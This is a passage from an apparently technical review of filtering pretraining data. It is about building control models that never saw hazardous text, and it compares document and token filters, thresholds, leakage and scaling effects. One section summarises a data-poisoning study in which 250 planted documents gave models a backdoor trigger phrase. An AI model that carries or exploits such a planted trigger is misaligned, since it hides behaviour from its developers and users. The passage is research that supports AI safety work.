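O'Brien and colleagues did not measure the filter's performance on the corpus, because labelling so much varied text is difficult. They infer from the fall in WMDP-Bio scores that recall was high enough. That inference is reasonable for the knowledge WMDP-Bio covers, but weaker for related knowledge that neither the benchmark nor its source papers cover. The sample documents they published all come from the removed text, so readers can use them to find documents the filter wrongly removed, but not ones it missed.

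In a blog post on the study, O'Brien and colleagues say they now think filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. The keyword list removed nearly a tenth of the training documents with little harm to most general benchmarks. This gives someone building a never-exposed control a good reason to accept many false alarms to reduce misses, at least if those benchmarks cover the benign knowledge the control needs to keep.

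### Comparing scorers on artificial documents

Chen and colleagues compared five kinds of scorer for their weapons filter, some of them in two versions. The scorers differ in cost and in how they use a definition of harm.

| Scorer | How it rates a document | Where its definition of harm comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted classifier | A large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, checks the document against a policy | The written policy |
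| Fine-tuned classifier | A much smaller model applies what it learned in training | Labelled harmful and harmless examples |
| Holdout loss | A program compares how well two models predict the document | The harmful documents used to prepare one of the models |
| FastText | A simple classifier combines learned scores for pairs of adjacent words | Labelled harmful and harmless examples |
| Named entities | A program measures how densely listed names occur | The list of names |

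To score documents by holdout loss, Chen and colleagues prepared a "canary" model that specialises in harmful text, either by fine-tuning a model on harmful documents or by putting such documents in its prompt. If the canary predicts a new document much better than an ordinary model does, the document probably resembles the harmful ones. Suppose the ordinary model's average loss per token is 3.0 and the canary's is 2.4. The perplexities (the exponential of the average loss) are then about 20 and 11, and a gap that large might be enough to flag the document. The method has no written rule and targets whatever resembles the chosen documents.

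The prompted classifier's narrow lead in F1 score on the artificial test documents may be partly due to how Chen and colleagues made them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet both wrote the documents and served as the prompted classifier, so the classifier was rating text from the same model or a close variant. The documents were also answers to exam-style questions on known subjects, whereas a real web page may have one paragraph on a hazardous subject and twenty on something else.

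Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues used the fine-tuned classifier as their main filter and tried the prompted one only as a second step. To measure each filter's effect, they pretrained pairs of models, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models had the same number of examples.

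The F1 scores were a poor guide, since adding the prompted classifier slightly raised the model's score on weapons-related questions. The increase could be noise, but the combined filter's failure to lower the score at all still needs explaining. Chen and colleagues suggested that the test documents were unrepresentative and that harm is difficult to define in a prompt. The filter's design may also be part of the reason. If the second step could only clear documents that the first had flagged, as in O'Brien and colleagues' pipeline, adding it could never remove more text at a given threshold. A prompted classifier that was too lenient with real documents would then return harmful text to the corpus, even if it did well on artificial ones.

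Chen and colleagues read samples of flagged text and found that the samples matched the material they wanted to remove, which is some evidence of good precision. To find out what went wrong with the second step, they would also need to read the documents it cleared. Labelling a few hundred real documents and scoring both classifiers on them would help to separate the two explanations. If the prompted classifier did well on real documents too, the artificial test documents could not be the cause.

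### How examples become the definition

A trained classifier withholds documents that resemble its positive examples, regardless of the written rule. O'Brien and colleagues used a written list of target subjects in their prompts for checking keywords and labelling web pages, but more than 90% of their classifier's target examples are papers from Li and colleagues' collection, or rewrites of those papers. Li and colleagues have not said which papers led to which benchmark questions, so an outsider often can't tell why a paper is in the collection. If the collection covers one family of viruses more thoroughly than another, the classifier may be better at finding text about the first, and a reader couldn't tell this from the written list alone.

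A keyword list can catch documents outside its target. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used one to remove text that depicts AI, or other intelligent non-human beings, in conflict with people. The researchers labelled 529 documents by hand, 230 of them as targets, and wrote a list with terms such as "Superintelligence" and "The Terminator". They aimed to catch all 230 while flagging less than 10% of the training data. The final list also catches documents about biology, ecology and military matters.

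The list was designed to have perfect recall on those 230 documents, so that result isn't independent evidence that it works. The documents came mainly from web pages containing science-fiction terms and from writing about AI safety. If hostile machines also appear in other kinds of text, such as song lyrics or sermons, the list could miss all of it and still have 100% recall on the 230 documents. The 10% limit also shaped the target, since even a relevant term would have had to be dropped if it was too common.

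A test set can have the same gaps as the scorer. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of up to about a billion weights with medicine as the target. They used a classifier to rank web documents by medical content and removed the highest-ranked ones from the training data, then used the same classifier to divide held-out documents into medical and general test sets. They note that the tests may therefore share the filter's blind spots. If the classifier rates advice on caring for a sick relative as general text, the model will train on that advice, and the medical test set won't contain any to reveal the mistake.

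Glarou and Jaggi therefore also tested their models on medical papers from PubMed and on medical exam questions, neither of which depended on their classifier. Their models did worse on these too, which suggests that the ranking had captured much of medicine in general. Classifier errors are especially harmful in their method because they also train the model to predict some of the removed documents badly, so a harmless document ranked too high can be suppressed as well as removed. They did not vary the classifier's quality, so it is unclear how much such errors affected their results.

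Sharing labelled examples lets others reproduce a control, but it is awkward when the examples concern weapons. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but kept back the filtered text as a precaution. Researchers can apply to Li and colleagues for the original papers. Alternatively, a second team could collect its own examples under the same written rule and train a second scorer on them. If the two scorers disagreed about a document, the developers would know that the rule alone had not settled whether to withhold it.

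## Removing whole documents or single tokens

If a classifier gives each document a single score, developers can only keep or remove the whole document. But a travel article may include a paragraph on malaria tablets, and a history of a war may include a page on its chemical weapons. Removing these documents discards a lot of harmless text, while keeping them leaves some target text in the training data. Developers can reduce this conflict by removing smaller units, such as passages or single tokens.

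### French in an English corpus

Small fragments of text can be enough to teach a model an ability. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, introduced GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model with 1.5 billion weights, trained on about 8 million web pages. The paper lists six passages from those pages in which French appears within English prose. In one, a speaker who hates the word "perfume" gives the French word for it. Another quotes a politician's post in French and then translates it. Rathi and Radford, who cite this case as a motive for filtering tokens, describe the corpus as English documents with occasional short runs of French. People could still get basic French from the model with suitable prompts.

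A document filter for French would probably have kept all six pages, since each is mostly in English. To catch them, it would have had to remove every English page with a French phrase in it.

Medicine is spread through other text in much the same way. Rathi and Radford's token classifier found medical tokens in about 77% of the documents in their corpus. More than a tenth of the tokens were medical in 37% of all documents, and a tenth or fewer were medical in about 40%. Their document classifier labelled 18% of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical according to the token labels.

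### How Rathi and Radford labelled tokens

For their medical experiment, Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They chose it because even their largest models did poorly on medical tests after training on ordinary web pages, so filtering those pages could have removed little medical ability. At each size, they compared a model trained on unfiltered data with one trained using document filtering and two trained using different kinds of token filtering.

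To label single tokens, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into features that each tend to respond to one kind of content. They took an existing one for Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, and had another language model write a short description of each feature. A third model then picked out the descriptions about medicine. After they dropped features with unreliable descriptions, about 600 medical features remained.

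A token counted as medical if at least two of these features responded to it at four or more standard deviations above their average. Requiring two features helped because some respond to health in a loose sense and would also pick up ordinary biochemistry. A token next to one already labelled medical then needed only a weak response from a single medical feature, and the program repeated this step until no more labels changed. In the phrase "insert the catheter", this lets the label spread from "catheter" to the other two words. Rathi and Radford chose the cutoffs mostly by looking at the results and describe the labels as noisy.

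Running a model with 9 billion weights over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they used these labels to train a smaller classifier. It had to use the words on both sides of a token, since "virus" may refer to a disease or to malicious software, and the clue may come later in the sentence. They therefore trained two small language models, one that processes text from left to right and one from right to left, and fitted a linear probe to their combined internal activity. With 224 million weights in each model, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894 on web pages. With 61 million in each, it still reached 0.880. The same kind of probe on ModernBERT-Large, the 395-million-weight model that O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned for their biology filter, scored 0.812.

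Many dangerous subjects may have no convenient set of features, so Rathi and Radford also trained the token classifier on labels that each token took from its sentence or document. The resulting filters were only slightly worse, so a team that has only labelled documents could still filter tokens.

### Masking the loss or removing the token

Rathi and Radford tried two ways of withholding medical tokens. Loss masking skips the loss at those tokens, so the model isn't trained to predict them, but they stay in its input. Removal also replaces each one with a placeholder, so the original token never enters the network.

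In the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter before lunch", only "catheter" is a medical token. Under masking, the model isn't trained to predict "catheter". But "catheter" is still in the context when the model predicts "before" and "lunch", so training adjusts the weights to make the internal representation of "catheter" more useful for predicting what follows. Rathi and Radford recognised that a masked model might learn about medical tokens this way.

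Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) found in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* that models do learn from masked text, and they recommend masking for that reason. They took OLMo 1B, an open model whose original corpus had been filtered for toxicity, and trained it further on 4 billion tokens that included toxic Reddit posts. They masked the loss on sentences that a classifier rated as toxic or possibly toxic. Linear probes on the resulting model separated toxic comments from harmless ones better than probes on the original OLMo or on a model trained on the toxic posts without masking. Training on only the non-toxic sentences from Reddit brought no such improvement, so the improvement must have come from the masked sentences.

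In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo on facts about invented authors and masked only the authors' names. After fine-tuning, the model gave fully correct answers to 20.8% of questions about them, up from 3.5%. It had connected the names with the facts, yet it wrote an author's name in only 4.1% of its answers, compared with 34.3% for a model fine-tuned without masking. The facts were unmasked, so this experiment doesn't show that a model can learn facts from masked text alone. *Inoculation Midtraining* relies on a similar effect. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes models that train on text with an invented marker word throughout and the loss masked at each occurrence, so that they learn to respond to the marker but not to write it.

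Only removal produces a model that was "never exposed" to the text. In the notation A(D without S), masking changes the training procedure A but leaves the corpus D whole. A masked model could be a reasonable control for a model that can't produce medical text, but it has still processed every word of that text.

Rathi and Radford's retraining tests support the same conclusion. They fine-tuned their filtered models on medical papers and counted how many tokens each one needed to match the unfiltered model's loss. At 1.8 billion weights, the model trained with tokens removed needed roughly four times as many as the model trained with tokens masked. The masked model may have needed fewer because it had already learned something about medical words from seeing them in context, but the experiment doesn't isolate this cause.

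Replacing medical text with placeholders doesn't remove all the information about it. The placeholders show where the text occurred and how long it was, and the surrounding words still carry information. A model can learn from "The nurse inserted the ___ before lunch" that nurses insert things. The ordinary model in the comparison has also never trained on text full of gaps, so the gaps themselves could cause part of any difference between the two models. Training another model with the same share of tokens hidden at random could check for this.

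### What token filtering costs in biology

To compare removing documents with removing tokens, Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million weights on many versions of the corpus, with 3% to 50% of the tokens filtered out. They then plotted each model's loss on medical papers against its loss on biology papers. For any given medical loss, the token-filtered models had a lower biology loss than the document-filtered ones. Developers can therefore withhold the same amount of medical knowledge while preserving more biology knowledge if they remove tokens instead of whole documents.

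This happened even though the document classifier had the higher F1 score, 0.941 against 0.894. The two scores aren't really comparable. The first measures agreement with a language model's verdicts on whole documents, and the second measures agreement with the autoencoder's labels on single tokens. Even a perfect document classifier can be a poor filter, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a corpus has 100 documents of 1,000 tokens each:

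- 10 are medical articles, each with 500 medical tokens
- 40 are about other subjects, each with 50 medical tokens
- 50 have no medical tokens at all

Suppose a corpus contains 7,000 medical tokens, and 5,000 of them are in 10 medical articles that total 10,000 tokens. A document classifier that removes exactly those 10 articles has an F1 score of 1, but measured in tokens, its precision is 50% and its recall is about 71%. Improving the classifier would not change these figures, because it already classifies every document correctly. A token classifier with 90% precision and 90% recall would remove 6,300 medical tokens and 700 harmless ones, compared with 5,000 of each for the document classifier.

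### Compute slowdown

Rathi and Radford summarise the strength of a filter as a compute slowdown. Larger models with more training reach a lower loss, so the unfiltered models trace a curve of medical loss against the amount of computation used in training. To rate a filtered model, they find the point on that curve with the same medical loss. If the filtered model took C_f units of computation and an unfiltered model needs only C_b to do equally well on medical text, then

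slowdown = C_f / C_b.

At 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for token removal. An unfiltered model could therefore match the token-filtered model's medical loss with less than 1/7,000 of the computation.

These ratios are easier to picture as model sizes. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of training tokens. Rathi and Radford increased the two together, so computation grew with the square of model size. With a slowdown of 30, the document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million weights (1.8 billion divided by the square root of 30). With a slowdown of 7,000, the token-filtered model was equivalent to an unfiltered model with about 22 million weights. The smallest model in the main series had 61 million, so the 7,000 figure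 appears to depend on extending the curve beyond the models they measured. That makes it less reliable than the figure of 30, but the gap between the two filters is so large that the comparison is hardly affected.

Both slowdowns grew with model size, because extra computation improved the filtered models' medical loss more slowly than the unfiltered models'. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples that slip through. The filter was about ten times less effective when they began masking only after 40% of training, so a control model that trains on unfiltered text for even part of its run is a poor substitute for one that never sees it.

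Measuring medical loss somewhat favours token filtering, which acts directly on the loss at medical tokens. Rathi and Radford also used their own labelling method to strip unrelated tokens from the test papers before computing the loss, so the test covers the kind of token that their filter was trained to find. A model can also score badly because it gives technical words a very low probability, regardless of what it knows about the subject.

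For this reason, they also trained the largest models to answer questions, and had a language model grade the replies to common health questions. The token-filtered models answered correctly at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, while document filtering reduced correct answers by less. Asked how adults usually get botulism, a form of food poisoning, the document-filtered model connected it with contaminated food but named the wrong bacteria. The model trained with masked tokens listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes, and the one trained with removed tokens gave a repetitive account of cell division.

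### A second comparison

Glarou and Jaggi compared their own version of token removal with document filtering, again with medicine as the target. Their document filter removed the highest-scoring documents until it had removed 20% of the corpus. Their token filter hid 15% of tokens, or 20% for the largest model. They then measured each model's loss on the correct answers to exam questions. The table shows how much each filter raised that loss above the unfiltered model's.

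| Weights | Medicine, document filter | Medicine, token filter | Biology, document filter | Biology, token filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 2.39 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 2.47 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 2.61 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 1,030 million | 1.27 | 3.04 | 0.44 | 1.01 |

Token filtering raised both medical and biology loss about twice as much as document filtering did. For both filters, the increase in biology loss was between 24% and 35% of the increase in medical loss, and the two percentages were nearly the same at each size. These results confirm that token removal is the stronger intervention but don't show that it is more selective. They don't contradict Rathi and Radford, because the filters were not set to produce equal medical loss. A document filter strict enough to raise medical loss by 2.5 might raise biology loss far more than the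 one in the table.

Glarou and Jaggi also fine-tuned the filtered models on medical papers, and their results show that a large slowdown is a poor indicator of how much training it takes to undo a filter. At about a billion weights, the token-filtered model needed 230,000 tokens of medical text, about 0.001% of the amount used in pretraining, to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers. The document-filtered model needed 100,000.

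Their models had not regained much medical knowledge by then. At 521 million weights, the token-filtered model's loss on medical exam answers was 2.64 above the unfiltered model's before fine-tuning, and still 2.34 above it once their losses on papers matched. The first figure differs slightly from the table because it comes from a single checkpoint. Models probably relearn vocabulary and style faster than the facts needed for an exam. Comparisons of an unlearned model with a token-filtered control should therefore use questions as well as the loss on medical text.

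### Long documents and chunked scoring

Long documents pose a further problem for document filters, because developers must combine the scores of a document's chunks into one decision. O'Brien and colleagues' filter removes the whole document if it flags a single chunk.

Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks, and that its errors on different chunks are independent. A harmless document with n chunks survives only if the classifier clears every one of them, so the chance of a false alarm is

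1 − 0.99^n.

The chance of removing a harmless document is 1% for a document with one chunk, about 5% with 5 chunks, 18% with 20 and 63% with 100. A classifier that looks very precise on short texts would therefore remove almost a fifth of harmless 20-chunk documents.

A classifier's errors within a document are correlated. If it wrongly flags a chapter on vaccine history, it may well flag the next chapter of the same book too, so the errors fall on fewer documents. In the extreme case, it wrongly flags either all of a document's chunks or none, and the false-alarm rate stays at 1% however long the document is. The true rate for a 20-chunk document is probably between 1% and 18%.

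The size of the chunks also matters. At ModernBERT's limit of 8,192 tokens, 20 chunks come to about 160,000 tokens, which is as much as a long book. Few web pages are that long. With a classifier limited to 512 tokens, an article of about 10,000 tokens would have 20 chunks, and the filter would remove many ordinary reports and review articles.

O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list has a similar bias, because it flags any document with two listed terms, regardless of length. The named-entity scorer that Chen and colleagues tested avoids this by measuring how densely the names occur. Glarou and Jaggi's document classifier avoids it by averaging the numerical representations of all the chunks before scoring the document. But one page of target text in a long, otherwise harmless book barely changes the average, so the filter is likely to miss it. Flagging a document if any one of its chunks scores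 as target text is safer for a never-exposed control, where missing target text is usually the more serious error.

Developers could also keep that rule but remove only the flagged chunk. In the example with a 1% error rate, they would lose 1% of the text in harmless 20-chunk documents instead of 18%. The filter would still catch the one bad page in a long book, but the pages around it would stay in the corpus. Wang and colleagues note that the team behind Dolma, OLMo's training corpus, removed some documents whole and only spans of text from others. They warn that cutting spans can leave a document incoherent.

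## How the threshold decides what the control has seen

Developers must choose the threshold t whatever scorer and unit of removal they use. A lower threshold reduces the model's residual exposure to target text but withholds more harmless text.

Suppose 0.1% of a 500-billion-token corpus, or 500 million tokens, is target text. A low threshold might give 98% recall at 10% precision, and a high one 80% recall at 50% precision.

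| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Target tokens withheld | 490 million | 400 million |
| Target tokens left in training | 10 million | 100 million |
| Harmless tokens withheld | 4.4 billion | 400 million |

The low threshold cuts residual exposure to a tenth but withholds 11 times as much harmless text, though still less than 1% of the corpus. Adjacent subjects such as general biology may lose a much larger share, because high-scoring harmless text tends to come from them. Even 98% recall leaves 10 million tokens of the target text in the corpus, about as much as 60 long books.

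### Thresholds in practice

A natural threshold for a classifier that outputs probabilities is 0.5, which withholds text that the classifier rates more likely than not to be target material. O'Brien and colleagues used 0.0105 for the classifier stage of their biology filter. The filter could therefore withhold a document that the classifier rated almost 99% likely to be harmless, if it contained at least two terms from the keyword list.

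The filter removed about 5% of the annealing documents at a threshold of 0.0105 and 2.02% at 0.5. In the pretraining data, the keyword list had flagged 8.42% of documents, but the filter removed only 0.94% at a threshold of 0.5.

The last figure is about 11% of the flagged pretraining documents. Llama, the language model that labelled a sample of flagged web pages, also classed 11% of the sample as target. A threshold of 0.5 therefore withholds about as many documents as we would expect from the labels, though not necessarily the same ones. The 0.0105 threshold withholds two and a half times as much of the annealing data as 0.5 does, and most of the extra text is probably harmless.

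O'Brien and colleagues filtered each stage of training with either the keyword list alone or the list plus the classifier at 0.0105, and trained a model with every combination. The unfiltered model averaged 39.7% on their two versions of WMDP-Bio, and the four filtered models averaged between 29.9% and 31.0%. Each version has about a thousand questions, so the differences among the filtered models could be due to chance. The documents the classifier returned to the corpus evidently taught the models little that WMDP-Bio tests.

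It would be useful to know at what threshold the scores start to rise, but O'Brien and colleagues report no benchmark scores for the model they trained and released with a threshold of 0.5. All the filtered models trained on the target text that the keyword list missed, because no classifier threshold can catch it. Their similar scores are therefore not evidence that residual exposure was small.

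For their main experiments, Rathi and Radford chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 score on held-out text. This is a fair way to compare filters, but F1 weights precision and recall equally, and for a control a missed document usually matters more than a false alarm. Glarou and Jaggi used a quota of 20% of the corpus. A quota is easy to reproduce, but it doesn't depend on how much target text the corpus contains. If a dangerous subject makes up 0.1% of a corpus, a quota of 0.05% leaves at least half of the text on that subject in the training data, however good the scorer is.

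### Labelling errors and aggressive filters

A threshold can only be as good as the scores it divides. To find out how much scoring errors matter, Rathi and Radford took the labels from their best token classifier and flipped a random share of them, so that some medical tokens counted as harmless and some harmless ones as medical. They then trained models with up to 521 million weights on each version of the corpus. If the classifier has accuracy a and they flip a share r of its labels, the new error rate is

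1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a).

Their classifier matched the sparse autoencoder's labels 89% of the time, so its error rate was 11% before any flipping. Flipping 5% of the labels raises it to about 15%, and flipping 20% raises it to about 27%. The filter weakened sharply with the first small increases in error, in the range where a developer would hope to work, and then levelled off.

This may be because the same loss of recall causes a larger relative increase in missed text when the classifier is more accurate to begin with. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of medical tokens, but only 86% after 5% of its labels are flipped. The share of medical text left in training rises from 10% to 14%, a 40% increase. For a classifier that already misses half the target, losing another four points would increase the missed text by only 8%.

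A real classifier's errors also tend to cluster, unlike random flips. A classifier with few examples of veterinary medicine might miss most text about it while catching nearly everything about human medicine. Most of the veterinary text would then stay in the training data, whereas random flips with the same overall recall would leave a small sample of every subject.

Developers who can't improve a classifier can lower its threshold. Rathi and Radford argue that this can make even a poor classifier work if the model is large enough. Suppose a filter withholds 98% of the target and 40% of everything else. The control then trains on 2% of the target and 60% of the harmless text, so the target becomes 30 times rarer relative to the rest. A large model might learn the harmless subjects well from what remains, while 2% of the target might be too little to learn from.

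To test this, they set thresholds that filtered out between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained models of several sizes at each setting. (Chen and colleagues also tried a range of thresholds for their weapons filter.) With larger models, the stricter settings came closer to the ideal of high medical loss and low loss on everything else. But stricter filtering also made the models worse in all areas.

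This sweep used their best classifier, so it shows a good classifier can still be useful when it withholds far too much. A poor one may give some target text such low scores that no practical threshold would catch it. The argument also assumes there is harmless text to spare. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which examines filters for quality rather than danger, finds that when training text is limited and compute is plentiful, a language model can do best with no filter at all. The largest models are the most likely to run short of text, so aggressive filtering may hurt them more than it hurt the small models in the sweep.

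### How missed text becomes knowledge

An estimate of residual exposure is only useful if developers know how much a model learns from that exposure. Shilov and colleagues measured this using Spanish as an unusually clean target. They trained models with up to 64 million weights on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, in the original English and in a Spanish translation by Claude 3 Haiku. Since they knew the language of every story, they could choose exactly how much Spanish a hypothetical filter would miss.

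The researchers first trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, then plotted each model's loss on Spanish text against the number of Spanish tokens in its training data. Even a small amount of missed Spanish lowered the loss quickly. They could also read the curve in reverse to find how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to match any other model's Spanish loss.

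They used this number to define a measure called leakage:

leakage = equivalent Spanish tokens ÷ Spanish tokens that the filter missed.

For data filtering, leakage is always 1. A filtered model is an ordinary model trained on the English stories and the missed Spanish ones, so the equivalent number of tokens is the number that the filter missed. A leakage of 1 means that the model learns as much from each missed token as it would have if nothing else had been filtered out, but the model can still be bad at Spanish.

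Developers could draw a similar curve for biology by adding known amounts of target text to the corpora of a few test models. They could then choose a threshold based on how much ability they would accept in the control, instead of picking a recall figure that sounds high. The curve would probably have a different shape, though, because any random sample of Spanish stories contains the common words and basic grammar, whereas a random sample of virology papers may omit a particular fact.

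Reading a curve in reverse also assumes that all of a model's ability comes from target text. *No Safe Dose* (2026) describes image generators that still produced unsafe pictures after training on a collection that contained none, according to the labelling software. The software may have missed some, but 15.3% of pictures were still unsafe when a model was trained on a collection that LlavaGuard, a safety classifier for images, had rated as safe. Some of the ability may come from combining harmless material. A perfectly filtered control would have that part too, so a low but persistent score isn't proof that the filter missed something.

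### Training on the target and deleting part of the network

Shilov and colleagues wanted a method that depends less on catching every document. In their alternative, selective gradient masking, a small part of the network is reserved for the target. For Spanish, they reserved 1 of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units in each layer, which are components that process the text. Training then treats three kinds of text differently:

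- For text labelled as Spanish, the program updates only the reserved weights.
- For text labelled as English, it switches the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- For unlabelled text, which includes any Spanish that the labeller missed, it trains the whole network as usual.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The method tolerates unlabelled Spanish text because the reserved weights soon specialise in Spanish. When Shilov and colleagues measured the updates that such text would cause, most of the change was in those weights.

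In one run, the labeller missed 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After the deletion, the model's Spanish loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of about 0.7%. In the largest model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% even when the labeller missed up to 40% of the Spanish. Smaller models had higher leakage. The method also somewhat increased the loss on English.

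These figures may slightly understate leakage. A network with deleted parts can give Spanish words extremely low probabilities, which raises its loss however much it has learned about Spanish. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this elsewhere in the study but left the correction out of the leakage comparison to keep the procedure simple.

Such a model is not a never-exposed control, however low its leakage, because it trained on all the Spanish text, about 720 million tokens. Spanish stories also directly changed the embeddings, the weights that represent each token at the network's input, and the deletion left those in place. More importantly, researchers want a control so that they can check whether a method like this one removes an ability, and using the edited model as the control would assume that it does. Shilov and colleagues judge their method against a model trained on perfectly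 filtered text.

### How often a fact must appear

For dangerous knowledge, the question is often whether the control has learned particular facts. In that case, the number of times each fact appears matters more than the total amount of missed text. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), researchers inserted invented facts into the training data of models with 360 million weights. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the facts rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000.

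Suppose a hazardous fact appears 5,000 times in a corpus. A filter with 98% recall would leave about 100 appearances, and one with 80% recall would leave about 1,000. Based on the measurements for invented facts, a control trained with the first filter would learn the fact only partly, while one trained with the second would learn it about as well as a model trained on the full corpus.

But exposure counts from one experiment don't apply directly to another, because facts compete for a model's limited capacity. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed biographies of invented people into ordinary web text. When 320,000 biographies made up 20% of the training data, a model with 70 million weights learned almost none of them, even after training on each one about 3,000 times. The model began to learn them once they made up more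 than about 30%.

Gu and colleagues explain this with limited capacity. A small model lowers its average loss most by storing common patterns, so it leaves out rare facts. A larger model has room for some of those too. Their theory predicts that the minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact falls as a power of model size. In one test, they made some biographies much more frequent than others and looked for the frequency below which models of each size stopped learning them. This threshold fell with the 1.15th power of model size, so a model ten times larger could learn facts about 14 times rarer.

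Knowledge that a filter misses could therefore be absent from a small control but present in a large one trained on the same filtered corpus. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found that two models with 6 and 7 billion weights needed far less exposure to facts than a model with 1 billion to represent them internally in a simple, consistent form. This is only weak support by itself, because the comparison includes just three models.

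What the control learns also depends on how the missed text is spread across facts. In another experiment, Gu and colleagues trained a model with 410 million weights on 1.28 million biographies, and it learned almost nothing from them. They then discarded half the biographies and repeated the others twice as often, keeping the total amount of biographical text the same. Accuracy rose to 37%. A filter that misses all the text on one narrow subject may therefore leave the control with more knowledge than a filter that misses the same number of tokens spread across the whole target, even though both have the same overall recall.

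### Whether larger models need stricter thresholds

The strongest reason to expect trouble at larger scales comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a training corpus to change a model's behaviour. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The planted documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, even though the larger models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

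Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The illustrative filter with 98% recall leaves 10 million target tokens, about 24 times as many. If a fixed number of documents is also enough to teach a dangerous ability, recall must rise as corpora grow. In a corpus 20 times larger with the same share of target text, a filter would need 99.9% recall to leave only 10 million target tokens.

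The results of Gu and colleagues fit this pattern surprisingly well. Developers usually increase the amount of training text along with model size. If both grow tenfold, the number of times a fact must appear for the model to learn it falls by only about 30%, while the share of the corpus it must make up falls by more than 90%.

Still, a trigger phrase is much easier to learn than virology. All the planted documents taught the same simple association, and nothing in the clean text contradicted it. A useful biological capability requires many facts and some ability to combine them, and 250 documents might mention each fact only once or twice. Souly and colleagues tested only narrow behaviours and left open whether more complex ones need more data. They also found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a related attack, so residual exposure early in training may matter less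 than the same amount of exposure near the end.

On the other side, the compute slowdown that Rathi and Radford measured grew with model size. But a growing slowdown does not mean that the filtered model's medical ability is shrinking, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that the filtered model's medical loss is always 0.5 higher than the unfiltered model's:

| Units of computation | Unfiltered loss | Filtered loss |
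|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

With 10 units of computation, the filtered model has a loss of 4.0, which an unfiltered model reaches with 1 unit, so the slowdown is 10. With 1,000 units, its loss is 3.5, which an unfiltered model reaches with 10 units, so the slowdown is 100. The filter now looks ten times stronger, but the difference in loss is the same and the filtered model has become better at medicine. Someone building a safeguard may care most about the growing slowdown. The filtered model's improvement matters more for a never-exposed control, because the control is supposed to lack the capability.

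In experiments Glarou and Jaggi published in November 2026, their document filter raised the loss on medical exam answers by roughly the same amount at every model size. This resembles the constant difference in the made-up example and is compatible with a growing slowdown. Their token filter had more effect in larger models, but they used a stricter threshold for the largest one, which may explain part of the increase.

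All of these filtering experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse and want to see it tested beyond 7 billion weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether larger models that learn more from each example need more extensive filtering. It also cites a 2025 study by Wallace and colleagues in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It is hard to tell whether scale was the reason, because developers often don't disclose how much text they removed.

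The evidence favours setting a threshold by how much target text it leaves in the corpus, and tightening it as the corpus grows. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover the threshold was too loose only after an expensive training run. An inexpensive check would be to plant harmless invented facts in the control's corpus, some ten times and others a hundred or a thousand times. Testing the control on those facts would show how many exposures a model of its size needs to learn one. A labelled sample of the text below the threshold would show whether real target facts appear that often.

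## Selecting data by its effect on the capability

A filter that selects text by topic can fail even if its scorer makes no mistakes, because text about the target is not always the text that teaches the ability. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that they trained their medical classifier to find tokens related to medical knowledge, although they wanted to remove the tokens that make a model better at medicine. They expect the two groups to overlap, and the large slowdown they measured suggests that they do in medicine. But they warn that some highly influential tokens may get past the classifier because their influence is hard to trace.

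In their view, the ideal filter would remove exactly the tokens that directly improve a dangerous capability. In principle, a developer would then not need a written rule about topics. This approach is most attractive for skills such as translation and programming, which a model can pick up from text that isn't about the skill.

### The smallest set that removes the ability

To select text by its effect, choose a test of the capability and a score c low enough to count as lacking it. The withheld set is then

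the smallest S for which models drawn from A(D without S, plus R) score c or less on average.

The definition uses an average because training is random. Someone still has to judge what is dangerous when choosing the test and the score, even though the definition doesn't mention a subject. Any flaw in the test carries over to the withheld set. For example, if a model can gain points on a multiple-choice test through exam technique, the set may include text that teaches exam technique.

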